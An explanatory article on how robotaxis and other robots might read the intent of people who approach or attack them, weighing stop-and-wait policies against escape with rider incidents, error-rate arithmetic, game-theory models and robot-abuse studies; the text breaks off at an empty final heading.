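# Telling hostile from harmless people: intent reading in robots and driverless cars

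## What the machine has to tell apart, and how it sees people

Embodied AI means AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a body, such as a car, a robot or a drone. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are the best-known kind. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Delivery robots carry food along pavements, and security robots patrol car parks and shopping centres. All of these machines meet strangers at close range. A few of the strangers need help and a few mean harm, so engineers are interested in intent, which is what a person is trying to do. A machine can only infer intent from what it senses, and people with very different intents can make the same movement.

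For example, a robotaxi has stopped on a city street at night with one passenger in the back. A man steps in front of it, slams both palms on the bonnet and shouts.

A man who stands in front of a driverless car and hits it with his hands may be ill. He may have severely low blood sugar or be in the middle of a psychotic episode, and be hitting the car only because it is nearby. In that case the car should stay where it is and someone should call an ambulance. He may instead be a harasser who has worked out that the car will not move while he stands there, and who enjoys the passenger's alarm. Then the car should keep its doors locked, put the passenger in touch with a member of staff, and drive off once there is room. A protester against driverless cars might behave the same way, and for him the car should wait or take another route. If the man is an attacker trying to get at the passenger,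 waiting may be the worst choice. The car should back away if the road behind is clear, and staff should call the police.

The man may instead be shouting because he has seen a child crawl under the car. The car must then stay still, because driving away, which would save a passenger from an attacker, could kill the child. Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat* explains that a driverless car typically cannot sense the space directly beneath it in real time, so the software infers what is there from earlier observations. Until somebody looks under the car, the man's shouting may be the only evidence that a child is there.

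### Four groups, with blurred edges

People in distress are ill, injured, lost, intoxicated or frightened, and need help whether or not they ask for it. Harassers try to frighten, insult or obstruct, usually for amusement or out of spite. Protesters obstruct or damage a machine to make a point to its owner or the public. Attackers mean to injure or trap people, or to wreck or rob the machine. Researchers use the term "robot abuse" for persistent obstruction, insults or violence directed at a robot, which can come from several of these groups.

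"Hostile" here means intending to frighten, trap or injure people or to damage the machine. Harassers and attackers are hostile, and so are protesters who intend damage, such as those who slash a tyre, but not those who only sit down in the road. The man warning about the child, like most people a robot meets, belongs to none of the four groups.

The groups overlap. A man in a psychotic episode who swings a metal bar at the windows is both in distress and attacking, so he needs an ambulance and the passenger needs to get away from him. People can also move quickly from one group to another. A harasser who climbs onto the bonnet may slip, hit his head on the road and become a casualty within a minute. A system that still classed him as hostile would then be acting on an outdated classification.

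The right response also depends on the kind of machine. A delivery robot has no passenger to rescue, which weakens the case for fleeing. A security robot may have to approach people whom everyone else avoids.

### From sensors to action

Engineers traditionally built driverless cars as a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). In newer "end-to-end" systems, they train these parts together to improve the final driving plan, though many of these systems keep recognisable internal stages. The old division is still the easiest way to follow how a car deals with the man at the bonnet.

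The car has to detect him first. Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidar units (which measure distance with laser light), 6 radars and a set of external microphones for its sixth-generation system, and Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless service with it in February 2026. Software combines the data from these sensors and marks out objects, including the man. Traditionally, it draws a box around him and labels it "pedestrian", which doesn't show whether he is standing or sitting or what he is doing with his hands. Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* (2022) describes a more detailed output, a set of three-dimensional points, mostly at the joints, from which the software can work out posture, gesture and the direction of the head. Gestures remain difficult in practice. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because of trouble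 at manually controlled intersections, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

Tracking then links the detections from one moment to the next, so that the man striking the bonnet is recorded as the same man who walked over from the left-hand kerb eight seconds ago. Prediction uses that history to forecast where he and everyone else nearby will be over the next few seconds. Planning generates possible paths for the car and picks one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer of onboard software that then checks the chosen path. With a man directly ahead, every forward path runs through him, so the car stays put whatever he intends.

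If the software cannot settle a situation, or could use more context, it can ask remote assistance staff for help. They see through the vehicle's cameras, talk to riders and advise the vehicle, usually without steering it. Waymo had about 70 such staff on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for roughly every 43 vehicles. They do not watch the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice. The truck company Aurora (2026) told US senator Edward Markey that its staff can likewise advise a truck but cannot drive it. Tesla told him that its staff may also nudge a car forwards or backwards, lock and unlock its doors and, as a last resort, drive it themselves at up to 10 miles an hour. In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Markey's office reported that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often staff intervene. The office also doubts the companies' assurance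 that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

Even when people make the judgement, the machine still has to detect that there is something to judge. If staff are not watching, they learn about the man at the bonnet only when the software sends a request or the passenger calls for help. People walk in front of stopped cars all day, so the software needs some sign that this encounter is different, such as the sound of the blow or an unusually long wait.

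Intent could be used at nearly every step. Detection software could label what the man is doing ("striking the vehicle") or, more ambitiously, judge him to be "aggressive". Prediction already depends on intent implicitly, because how long he will stand there depends on why he came. The planner could give more weight to leaving if an earlier stage had marked him as dangerous.

The most obvious tool for recognising hostility is a vision-language model, which takes images or video with text and answers in words. Waymo runs one alongside its faster perception software, for rare scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry. The company gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, where the car has room to drive past but the model can send a signal that prompts it to take another route or turn round. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the company's model producing semantic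 labels and written rationales as well as predictions about other road users. A vision-language model could also signal that a person is attacking the car, though hostile intent is much harder to recognise than a fire.

A driverless car's software might also learn to judge intent without anyone designing it to. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Waymo's software learns how to represent each road user, whereas older designs filled in a fixed list of attributes. If certain postures or clothes were associated with trouble in the training data, the learned representation could include that association, and an auditor would have no field labelled "hostile" to inspect.

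### What next, what now, and why

A system watching the man could estimate what he will do next, what he is doing now, and why he is doing it. People who write about these systems often don't distinguish between the three.

*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) distinguishes crossing a road from intending to cross it. A camera can record a crossing, but an intention to cross is a state of mind that nobody can observe directly and that leads to a crossing only if circumstances permit. Rasouli and Kotseruba found that the literature uses "intention prediction" and "action prediction" about equally often, and nearly always means the event. So when a company or a paper reports that a car reads pedestrians' intentions, it probably means crossing prediction, which is forecasting whether a pedestrian will step into the vehicle's path within the next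 few seconds. Such a forecast is useful, but it doesn't show whether the pedestrian is angry.

Recognising what someone is doing now is a separate task from inferring their aim. In *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021) define activity recognition as putting the right label on raw sensor data, and goal recognition as inferring a person's aim from a series of such labels. Goal recognition is difficult partly because the same movement can serve different aims. The paper's example is a lifted leg, which can be part of a ballet or a fight. People can also pursue the same aim through very different movements, such as standing on tiptoe or climbing on a chair to reach a high shelf.

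Human observers rely heavily on context to judge what someone intends. *Learning to understand others' actions* gives the example of a person raising a hand in the street, who may be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp. Only the surroundings make one more likely than the other. Psychologists disagree about how much observers depend on context. *The visible face of intention* argues that a person's aim leaves traces in the fine detail of a movement, and that observers are sensitive to them. If so, a good enough camera might pick up some of those traces too, though it would have to do so at night, in rain, and with people it has never seen before.

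Goal recognition has another weakness that matters in the case of the child under the car. As *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* points out, a person's goal is never among the observations, so the software has to infer it from the fragments it does observe. Many methods compare those fragments with a library meant to cover every plan the person might be carrying out. If the library includes "attack" and "protest" but not "warn the passenger", even the best match for the bystander will be wrong.

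Van-Horenbeke and Peer also distinguish people by how they behave towards whoever is observing them. Most pedestrians act as they would if no one were watching. An attacker may conceal what he is doing or put on an act, while the bystander does his best to make himself understood. The observer can also act. A car with a speaker and a microphone can ask what is wrong, and it might learn more from the answer than from another ten seconds of video.

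How much the man's intent matters depends on the decision. The car can avoid hitting him without working out why he is there, but a person or a system has to form a view of his motives before choosing whether to call an ambulance, call the police or reverse quickly down the street.

### Counting the errors

A detector of hostility or distress can raise a false alarm, by flagging a condition that is absent, or make a miss, by failing to flag one that is present. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is how often the condition occurs among all encounters.

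Suppose that 10,000 people come right up to stopped robotaxis, that 20 of them are hostile (a base rate of 0.2%), and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Flagged as hostile | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 18 | 2 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless | 499 (false alarms) | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

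The detector catches nine hostile people in ten, which sounds good. Yet of the 517 people it flags, only 18 are hostile, or about one in 29. The low base rate is responsible: 5% of a very large harmless group far outnumbers 90% of a tiny hostile one. In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and base rate b, the share of alarms that are real is

s × b ÷ (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)).

If 200 of the 10,000 were hostile, the same detector would be right in about 27% of its alarms. A specificity figure is therefore of little use without knowing how common hostility is where the machine will work.

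Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The detector in the table is correct for 95% of people, but one that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.8% and useless. Engineers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how much evidence the detector requires before it raises an alarm. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Measuring a detector's real error rates requires tests on matched scenes in which the movement stays the same and the intent changes.

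The same arithmetic applies to detecting distress, and the two detectors can fail together. If the software flags a man with dangerously low blood sugar as hostile, it has raised a false alarm about hostility and very probably missed his distress, and the car may drive away from someone who needs an ambulance.

### Three views of what the machine should do

All sides in this debate agree that the car should not drive into anyone, but they disagree about which estimates the machine may act on. Some think it should stop for anyone nearby and stay stopped, whoever the person is. Those who worry most about trapped passengers think it should recognise hostile people and get away from them. Others think it should respond only to visible acts, such as a blow to a window, and leave humans to judge motive.

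## The case for stopping for anyone nearby

Robotaxis already behave much as the first view recommends. They stop when a person is close and stay stopped until the person moves away. The doors stay locked, the cameras record, and the passenger or the operator's staff call for help. Waymo's staff follow the same rule. When a man attacked an occupied car in San Francisco in January 2026, Waymo staff told the passengers that they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, which reprints a New York Times report.

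Passengers cannot take the wheel and have few other ways to overrule the car. They can change the destination or have the car pull over, but support staff cannot choose its route, as Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher explained in The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted*. If the car stops in the road, Waymo asks riders to stay inside with their seat belts on and contact support. When a car cannot continue by itself, Waymo sends a roadside team to drive it by hand and expects the team to arrive within a few minutes. Riders in immediate danger should call 911 or press an emergency button in the app, according to Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*.

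California's Public Utilities Commission requires each operator to describe in a Passenger Safety Plan how it will respond to unsafe situations inside and outside the car, and gives "hostile individuals" as an example (CPUC, 2026). On 28 January 2026, the same month as the San Francisco attack, Waymo asked the commission to approve an updated plan (*Advice Letter 0004*, 2026).

### Why waiting is the default

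Most people who come close to a stopped robotaxi want nothing from it. They are crossing the road, unloading a van or taking a photograph. If a car used the hypothetical detector from the previous section and drove off at every alarm, it would start moving beside about 28 harmless people for each hostile one. One of those harmless people might be kneeling by a wheel, or trying to tell the passenger about a child under the car.

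A stationary car can hardly hurt anyone outside it, whereas a car that pulls away can crush a person its sensors have missed. A car that has waited a minute can also still leave. But if the person outside is an attacker, waiting gives him time to break the glass. Supporters of the rule assume that the doors and windows will usually hold until he loses interest.

The rule also means the software doesn't have to judge character. The car only has to detect that somebody is there and how close they are, which lidar and cameras do well, and it treats a drunk, a protester and a lost tourist alike. Engineers can test that with dummies and actors. Investigators can check afterwards whether the car complied, which would be much harder if the decision depended on whether a man had looked dangerous. The rule also lets anyone who urgently needs a robotaxi to stay still, like the bystander who has seen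 the child, keep it there by standing in front of it.

Waymo's safety record is the best evidence that caution around pedestrians prevents many injuries. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Seven of its crashes injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. In a statement of 24 September 2026, Waymo said there had been 841 fewer crashes with injuries of any kind.

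To estimate the human rate, Waymo takes police crash records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. It cannot adjust for time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. Another limitation, raised by analysts cited in Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. These limitations are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold difference in pedestrian injuries.

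The figures cover the whole driving system, however, and most of what it does has nothing to do with attackers, so they don't show how many people the stop-and-wait rule has saved. A car that kept all its ordinary caution and drove away only from confirmed attacks would keep nearly all of the benefit. But the system had only seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles, so an escape rule that caused seven more by mistaking harmless people for attackers would double the total.

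### How often it happens

For two years, Waymo has described attacks on occupied cars as rare. In 2024 it told KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, that such situations were "exceedingly rare" and that it was giving about 100,000 rides a week. Teicher called them "extremely rare" later that year. In 2026 another spokesperson, Katherine Barna, called the January attack a "rare occurrence".

The company has given no figures with any of these statements. At one stage of its rulemaking, the regulator, CPUC, noted that neither of its driverless programmes required detailed information about incidents without a collision, such as cars that stop and fail to move on. So nobody outside the companies can calculate a reliable rate per ride.

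Attacks on passengers' rides could be "extremely rare", as Waymo says, and still frighten many people. Waymo made 15 million trips in 2025, according to the Star. If people outside had attacked or trapped one ride in every 100,000, there would have been 150 such incidents that year, or about three a week, and most might never have reached a newspaper. Waymo's claim is plausible, but the company is describing its own service, and rarity becomes less reassuring as the number of rides grows.

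### What happened to the riders

In September 2024 Amina Green, a technologist and writer, was riding in a Waymo when it stopped at a red light on Mission Street and a man blocked its way. He left, came back with a second man, and the two stood in front of the car demanding her phone number. The car stayed put and showed a message that help would come shortly. The men left after a few minutes, but KQED reports that the car moved only after she pressed the support button. Staff told her they had seen the men through the cameras. They asked whether she wanted the police, which she didn't, and later gave her a free ride. The delay after the men left was a fault in how the system recovered, and Waymo could fix it without giving up the rule of stopping for anyone nearby.

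Other riders had similar trouble that autumn. A man knocked on the window of a car waiting at a red light, briefly showed what looked like a knife, and walked away before the rider, Elliot, had time to call anyone. Elliot told The Washington Post that he wished someone could have "slammed on the gas". In another case, men jumped on and off a stopped car, and a bystander said that the women inside had got out and then were locked out, which supports the advice to stay inside. Gazetteer SF looked for reports of robotaxi passengers being violently assaulted or robbed and found none at the time.

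In May 2025, a more organised group of five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author and speaker, in Los Angeles. They forced the car to stop, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. After about five minutes they gave up and rode away.

The attack of January 2026 was more violent. Doug Fulop, a technology worker, was riding home in a Waymo with two other people when a man crossed in front of the car, doubled back and began screaming. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car, and shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. The passengers called 911 and Waymo, whose staff stayed on the phone but refused to move the car. About six minutes later, bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. The police arrived shortly afterwards. Fulop thought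 the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting the same window.

Late at night on 9 May 2026, two men stopped a Waymo at Pierce and Lombard streets in San Francisco's Marina district, with Sherman Watson in the front passenger seat. One grabbed the bumper, and the car froze. As the men climbed on the car and smashed its windows, Watson asked support staff to move it, but they declined, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson had no way to sound the horn. Watson said he had feared for his life. He reported a possible cut from the glass and went into therapy.

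Green's, Sorman-Nilsson's and Fulop's ordeals all ended when the people outside lost interest or turned to something else, not because of anything the car or the staff did. The locked doors held in all three cases, as supporters of the rule would predict, but in Watson's case the windows failed.

### Safer than what?

The riders drew different conclusions. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a while and says he will avoid it at night unless the company changes its policy. Sorman-Nilsson felt safe throughout. He thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse, or made him hand over his wallet, and he took comfort in the cameras. Green felt like a "sitting duck" during the incident but still preferred the robotaxi to ride-hailing, where drivers had watched videos at the wheel or made her uncomfortable in other ways.

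These verdicts differ partly because each rider imagines a different driver. Fulop imagines one who gets his passengers away from danger, and Sorman-Nilsson imagines one who panics. Green considers the driver himself the risk, and she faces that risk on every ride, whereas strangers rarely surround a car. Waymo now advertises on much the same reasoning as Green's. Chemello (2026), in *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis*, describes with unease a campaign that relies on women feeling safer without a driver.

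All of these people chose to speak to reporters, so they cannot represent riders in general. But their accounts weaken the assumption that anyone trapped in a robotaxi will want it to flee. They also suggest that a rider can reasonably prefer robotaxis overall and still want the rule changed. Elliot and the other riders who spoke to The Washington Post said their experiences with Waymo had generally been positive, but they wanted its cars to respond better to threats.

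### A rule that anyone can exploit

The main objection is that people can learn that a car will stop for anyone nearby and use this to hold riders in place. Laughing cyclists delayed a Waymo carrying a Washington Post reporter through Golden Gate Park by weaving in front of it. In 2024 a man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped car with passengers inside. A man with a hatchet chased several taxis belonging to Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, sometimes while they had passengers (Fortune, 2025).

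Someone who blocks a robotaxi can be sure that it won't edge forward or mount the kerb, as a human taxi driver might. In models that treat yielding as bargaining, a party that always gives way encourages others to take advantage. The Autopian, a motoring website, points out that a human driver may also break traffic rules to protect passengers, and asks whether the legal standards for self-defence could apply to a machine. Phil Koopman, who studies self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gazetteer SF that a human driver is the "captain of the ship", responsible for whatever happens aboard. A computer that can only navigate traffic doesn't fill that role.

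Supporters of the rule can answer this fairly well when someone is standing directly in front of the car. Green had two men in front of her and, as she told them, traffic waiting. A human driver would have been stuck too, unless he was willing to drive at them. The robotaxi doesn't pose that threat, and a company could make it credible only by building a car that sometimes drove at people.

People would exploit an escape rule too. Pranksters who now stop robotaxis by standing in front of them would soon learn to make them drive away by slapping a window, and a car reversing away from a prank could hit a bystander. Under the present rule, a prank delays the passenger and perhaps frightens them badly.

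Supporters also say that courts should deal with attackers, using the car's recordings as evidence, but so far this has worked unevenly. The SF District Attorney has prosecuted Walker Reed Quinn over a series of alleged attacks on Waymo cars in July and August 2025, but the complaint alleges that he was already on release in other felony cases, one of which also involved damage to a Waymo. Waymo refused to give Watson the footage of the attack on him. The police recorded the incident as "malicious mischief", and Barmann reports that they could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges. If the recordings are part of the reason for keeping riders in a stopped car, riders should be able to use them.

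Waymo could release footage to victims and give passengers a horn without moving any car near a pedestrian. Barmann wrote in July 2026 that the company had done little about the problem, and it does not appear to have changed its policy since.

The refusal by support staff is the hardest thing to defend. Software may be unable to tell an attacker from a man having a seizure, but a person watching Fulop's attacker through the cameras could probably have told the difference. Koopman doubts that call-centre workers could grasp a situation in time to help, and has suggested trained crisis staff instead. His doubt fits Elliot's encounter with the knife, which was over almost at once, much better than it fits attacks that lasted six and ten minutes.

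Waymo's staff sometimes act against people because of what they are doing. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that the company disabled a car and alerted the police because two 15-year-old passengers were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. But stopping a car is a much safer way to intervene than setting one in motion. A man who is gripping the bumper or trying to lift the car could go under a wheel if it pulled away, however sure the staff were of his motives. That risk is a good reason to refuse to move the car while he has hold of it. Once he lets go and steps back, the decision depends on how much clearance the car needs to leave safely, which staff and software can judge without knowing why he attacked it.

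## The case for recognising hostility and getting away

Recognising hostility is most useful in the minute before someone reaches the vehicle, because a robotaxi may have no safe way to leave once a person is holding its bumper. A moving car can turn into a side street when a group spreads across the road ahead, and a car waiting at the kerb can pull out while the road is clear. A delivery robot can head for a busy shop entrance. Any of them can sound an alarm to deter people who are still some way off.

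The machine loses these options if it waits. Motherboard's *Why self-driving cars could be a dream come true for car thieves* suggests that criminal gangs could exploit a car's caution to "herd" it into a place where they could seize it or hurt the person inside. Once people surround the car, it cannot leave without hitting someone, even if its software classifies them as dangerous with complete certainty.

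Attackers can also block part of a car's view. Choudhry and Das (2026), in *REVIVE*, ran an object detector on 500 pairs of camera images, one clean and the other partly covered by patterns imitating paint, stickers or mud. The detector missed about four in ten objects in the covered images. Their software recognises damage to the image but doesn't identify the attacker. If it cannot restore the image well enough, the car has to rely on its other sensors, drive in a restricted mode or stop. A robotaxi with 13 cameras and lidar can still detect its surroundings when one lens is covered. But a car that flees with part of its view missing endangers bystanders more than one that turned off the street before its view was blocked.

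False alarms also do less harm when the car acts early. The hypothetical detector described earlier flags about 28 harmless people for every hostile one, and a car that starts moving beside each of them risks hurting somebody 28 times. If the car could take another street before reaching them, and each detour added two minutes, passengers would lose about an hour in total for each attack avoided. Many people would accept that delay after reading about Watson's ten minutes in the Marina.

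That estimate is too favourable because the detector's figures were for people who come right up to a stopped car. Software that assessed everyone in sight would cover far more harmless people. If only one person in 5,000 were hostile, the same detector would raise about 278 false alarms for each real one, and the car would constantly be taking detours. To act early, a car needs a much narrower trigger than someone looking hostile from across the street.

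A detour can also help show who is hostile, much as soldiers probe a suspect by giving him something to react to. Suppose a car turns off whenever the detector flags someone, and hostile people are 40 times as likely as harmless ones to follow it. Of the 517 people flagged earlier, 18 were hostile and 499 were not. Among those who follow, the odds of being hostile are 18 × 40 to 499, so about 59% are hostile, compared with 3.5% of everyone flagged. The figure of 40 is invented, and the calculation assumes that harmless people who fool the detector are no more likely to follow than other harmless people. Some harmless people run after cars, such as a friend holding the passenger's phone or a bystander who has seen a child in danger. If the child is under a stationary car, the car cannot safely try the detour.

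### What happens when a car always gives way

Supporters of escape also argue that people learn to take advantage of a machine that always yields. Millard-Ball (2016) made this argument about pedestrian crossings in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. He used the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

A simplified version needs only two numbers. A pedestrian gains 1 by crossing at once in front of a car that yields, and loses L if it does not. Waiting is worth 0. If the car fails to yield with probability q, crossing is worth on average

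(1 − q) × 1 − q × L,

which is more than 0 when q is below 1 ÷ (1 + L). If being hit is 100,000 times as bad as a few seconds' wait, crossing pays only when the car fails to yield less than about once in 100,000 times. Few people would trust an unknown human driver that far, since he may be drunk or looking at his phone. But a car known always to yield has q = 0, and then crossing always pays, however terrible a collision would be. This holds as long as the car has room to brake.

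UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* describes Millard-Ball's model, in which pedestrians gave way to human drivers but asserted the right to cross in front of self-driving cars. He did not think this was entirely bad. Planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalkers, or accept slower cars and build streets around people on foot. An impatient pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi delays its passenger by a few seconds and may be making the city more pleasant to walk in.

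Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, turned the single decision into a series called Sequential Chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point at right angles, over ground divided into squares. On each turn both choose at the same moment whether to move one square or two. If they reach the point together, both suffer a large loss, and otherwise they lose only the time they spent. With the car y squares away and the pedestrian x squares away, the four possible next positions are

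(y − 1, x − 1), (y − 1, x − 2), (y − 2, x − 1) and (y − 2, x − 2).

The value of each position depends on the values of the four positions that can follow it, so a computer can solve the game by working backwards from the end. In the solution, each side becomes more likely to slow down as the gap closes, but neither is ever certain to, so a small chance of collision always remains. That chance gives the pedestrian a reason to let the car through. Without it, pedestrians can stop the car every time, which roboticists call the "freezing robot problem".

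No designer may use this solution as it stands. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call deliberate collisions unethical and point out that the law might treat a death caused by such programming as murder. They look instead for smaller penalties that a car could impose more often. In the simple game, if every crossing brings a penalty c, crossing is worth 1 − c, so the penalty only has to outweigh the few seconds saved. They mention sounding the horn and spraying water, but they have mostly studied moving the vehicle close enough to make the pedestrian uncomfortable. This might suit a slow delivery robot, but a two-tonne car has much less room for error.

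A penalty for everyone who crosses would fall mainly on people who have a right to cross. A fair penalty would apply only to those who obstruct the machine on purpose. So once designers rule out the threat of collision, the bargaining argument still requires the machine to recognise hostility, or at least deliberate obstruction.

### How well the game fits real people

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, ran the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers walked across its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second and a person on board could cut the power. The volunteers had to take small steps to match its speed. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian won 57% of the time. The volunteers' choices fitted the model best if they regarded a collision as no worse than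 losing three seconds.

Nobody would risk serious injury to save three seconds, but this vehicle was too slow to do much damage, and the volunteers knew that the operator could intervene. The operator made three emergency stops, and the volunteers involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three incidents are not many, but the simple game predicts this behaviour when people believe that q is close to zero. In earlier virtual-reality experiments by Camara and Fox, where the simulated car could hit participants, people cared far more about avoiding a collision than about saving time.

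These volunteers were all trying to cross the road, whereas a harasser doesn't want to cross, and his reward lasts for as long as he can keep the car stopped and frighten the person in it. A man in a rage or a psychotic episode may not be weighing L. Raising the risk of collision might not deter either man, and it could make the encounter more exciting for some.

Escape can reduce a harasser's reward without threatening anyone. If he enjoys each minute he holds a car, a car that gets away after one minute gives him a tenth of the enjoyment he would get from ten. This is a better argument for getting away than any from the crossing game. It fails for people who would enjoy making the car run, such as pranksters who might slap a window just to set it moving.

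Organised attackers could plan around it too. *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles* (2019) models a contest between attackers and the operators of driverless taxi and courier fleets, using real courier routes in ten cities. Attackers had the advantage in most cases because they could exploit weak points in the road network, and most of the cities would have needed better infrastructure to defend the vehicles. Turning away from one blocked street doesn't help a car much if the attackers have chosen the streets well.

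### A robot that left before trouble started

The best evidence for early escape comes from a study of a robot among children in a Japanese shopping mall. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) had the robot avoid likely abuse by going for a while to a safer place, such as one with more people. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), two of whom had worked on the earlier study, report in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* that this reduced the number of cases of abuse. They add that the children still disrupted its work, because the robot had to stop working to escape.

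To leave early, a robot needs some forecast of abuse, but the forecast need not involve anyone's motives. A designer could use a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that the model considers only how many other children are with the first one, n, and how many seconds the encounter has lasted, t. With weights invented to show the arithmetic, the sum might be

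z = −3 + 0.6n + 0.003t,

and the probability of abuse is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z).

With three other children for 30 seconds, z is −3 + 1.8 + 0.09, or −1.11, which gives a probability of about 0.25. With one other child for 200 seconds, z is −1.8 and the probability is about 0.14. The table also shows two shorter encounters for comparison.

| Other children | Seconds | z | Probability of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
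| 0 | 30 | −2.91 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 30 | −2.31 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 200 | −1.80 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 30 | −1.11 | 0.25 |

With these weights, one more child raises the predicted risk as much as 200 more seconds do, and a group of four has a predicted risk of 0.23 as soon as it arrives. A designer would have to estimate the real weights from encounters recorded where the robot will work.

A robot like the one in the mall can tolerate false alarms because each one does so little harm. If it left at a predicted risk of 0.25, about three groups in four would not have harmed it, but they would lose only the chance to look at it. A security robot that left whenever four teenagers approached would insult them more, and it would also be failing at its job.

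Driving away interrupts a robotaxi's work less than fleeing interrupts the mall robot's, because a robotaxi is usually supposed to be going somewhere. But it is far heavier than the mall robot, and it cannot drive into a crowd. To move towards bystanders, it would have to choose a busier street or stop outside a hotel where staff could help.

### Why people do it, and what makes them stop

A machine that cannot leave might still persuade people to stop. Whether this works depends on why they started, and for children the usual reasons are fairly innocent. Nishiwaki and colleagues cite interviews in which children who had mistreated robots mostly said they did it out of curiosity, for enjoyment or because of pressure from friends. They also cite research showing that abuse escalates gradually, often after one child has watched another do it, and becomes very hard to stop once several have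 joined in. This is a good reason for a robot to act before a group forms.

Adults mistreat robots as well. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) reviews cases ranging from verbal harassment to deliberate destruction, often with no threat or provocation from the robot. People tend to feel more empathy for robots with more human features. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a small humanoid robot or a person offered passers-by free gifts. Twenty-one people stole cookies from the robot, and nobody stole any from the person. Nine touched the robot uninvited, and eight of those pressed its power button repeatedly. The robot was programmed to respond "Do not touch me". Two people walked away quickly, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters stepped in.

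This suggests that a recorded warning may not protect a robotaxi. If people are provoking the machine to see what it will do, any response rewards them. Nishiwaki and colleagues report that neither polite nor strong words had worked well in earlier trials, and that attempts to arouse pity had not worked either.

They tried three kinds of anger instead. A "furious" robot shouted, talked fast and swung its arm. A "quiet" one looked down and spoke in a low voice as if barely restraining itself, and a "scolding" one lectured the child in adult language. In an online survey, 112 adults confirmed that all three seemed angry. The researchers then put 23 children aged seven to nine, one at a time, in a room with a patrolling robot. Each child had four six-minute sessions, one with each kind of anger and one with only calm requests to move. The robot wore a different hat and name tag each time so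 that it would seem like a different robot.

The robot's anger depended on a score that rose by 2 points a second while someone blocked it and fell by half a point a second when the way was clear. Mild anger began at 65 points, after about 33 seconds of continuous blocking, and strong anger at 95, after about 48 seconds.

Only furious anger significantly changed the children's behaviour. They blocked the furious robot 2.91 times on average, compared with 4.65 times for the calm one, a fall of 37%. The total time they spent blocking it did not fall significantly, partly because a few children kept blocking it for a long time whatever it did. In interviews, 13 of the 23 said that the robot's behaviour made them curious or amused them. One said, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say."

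The experiment was also somewhat artificial. An adult assistant showed each child how to block the robot and encouraged them to try, so some may have thought it was a game they had permission to play. The experiment also doesn't show that shouting would calm an adult who is already punching a car. Nishiwaki and colleagues doubt whether robots should frighten children at all, and suggest that any robot using anger should build up to it slowly, after politer methods have failed. A false alarm would matter more here than in the mall, because the robot would be shouting at a child who had done nothing wrong.

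An alarm might also work by bringing help. Nishiwaki and colleagues describe two laboratory studies in which people stepped in after the mistreated robot, or other robots beside it, reacted emotionally. The robots were small and only two people were present in each study, so people on a street could react very differently. In Fulop's case, the bystanders cheered his attacker on. A busier place has more people who might help a passenger, but also more who might join the attack.

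### What happens to cars

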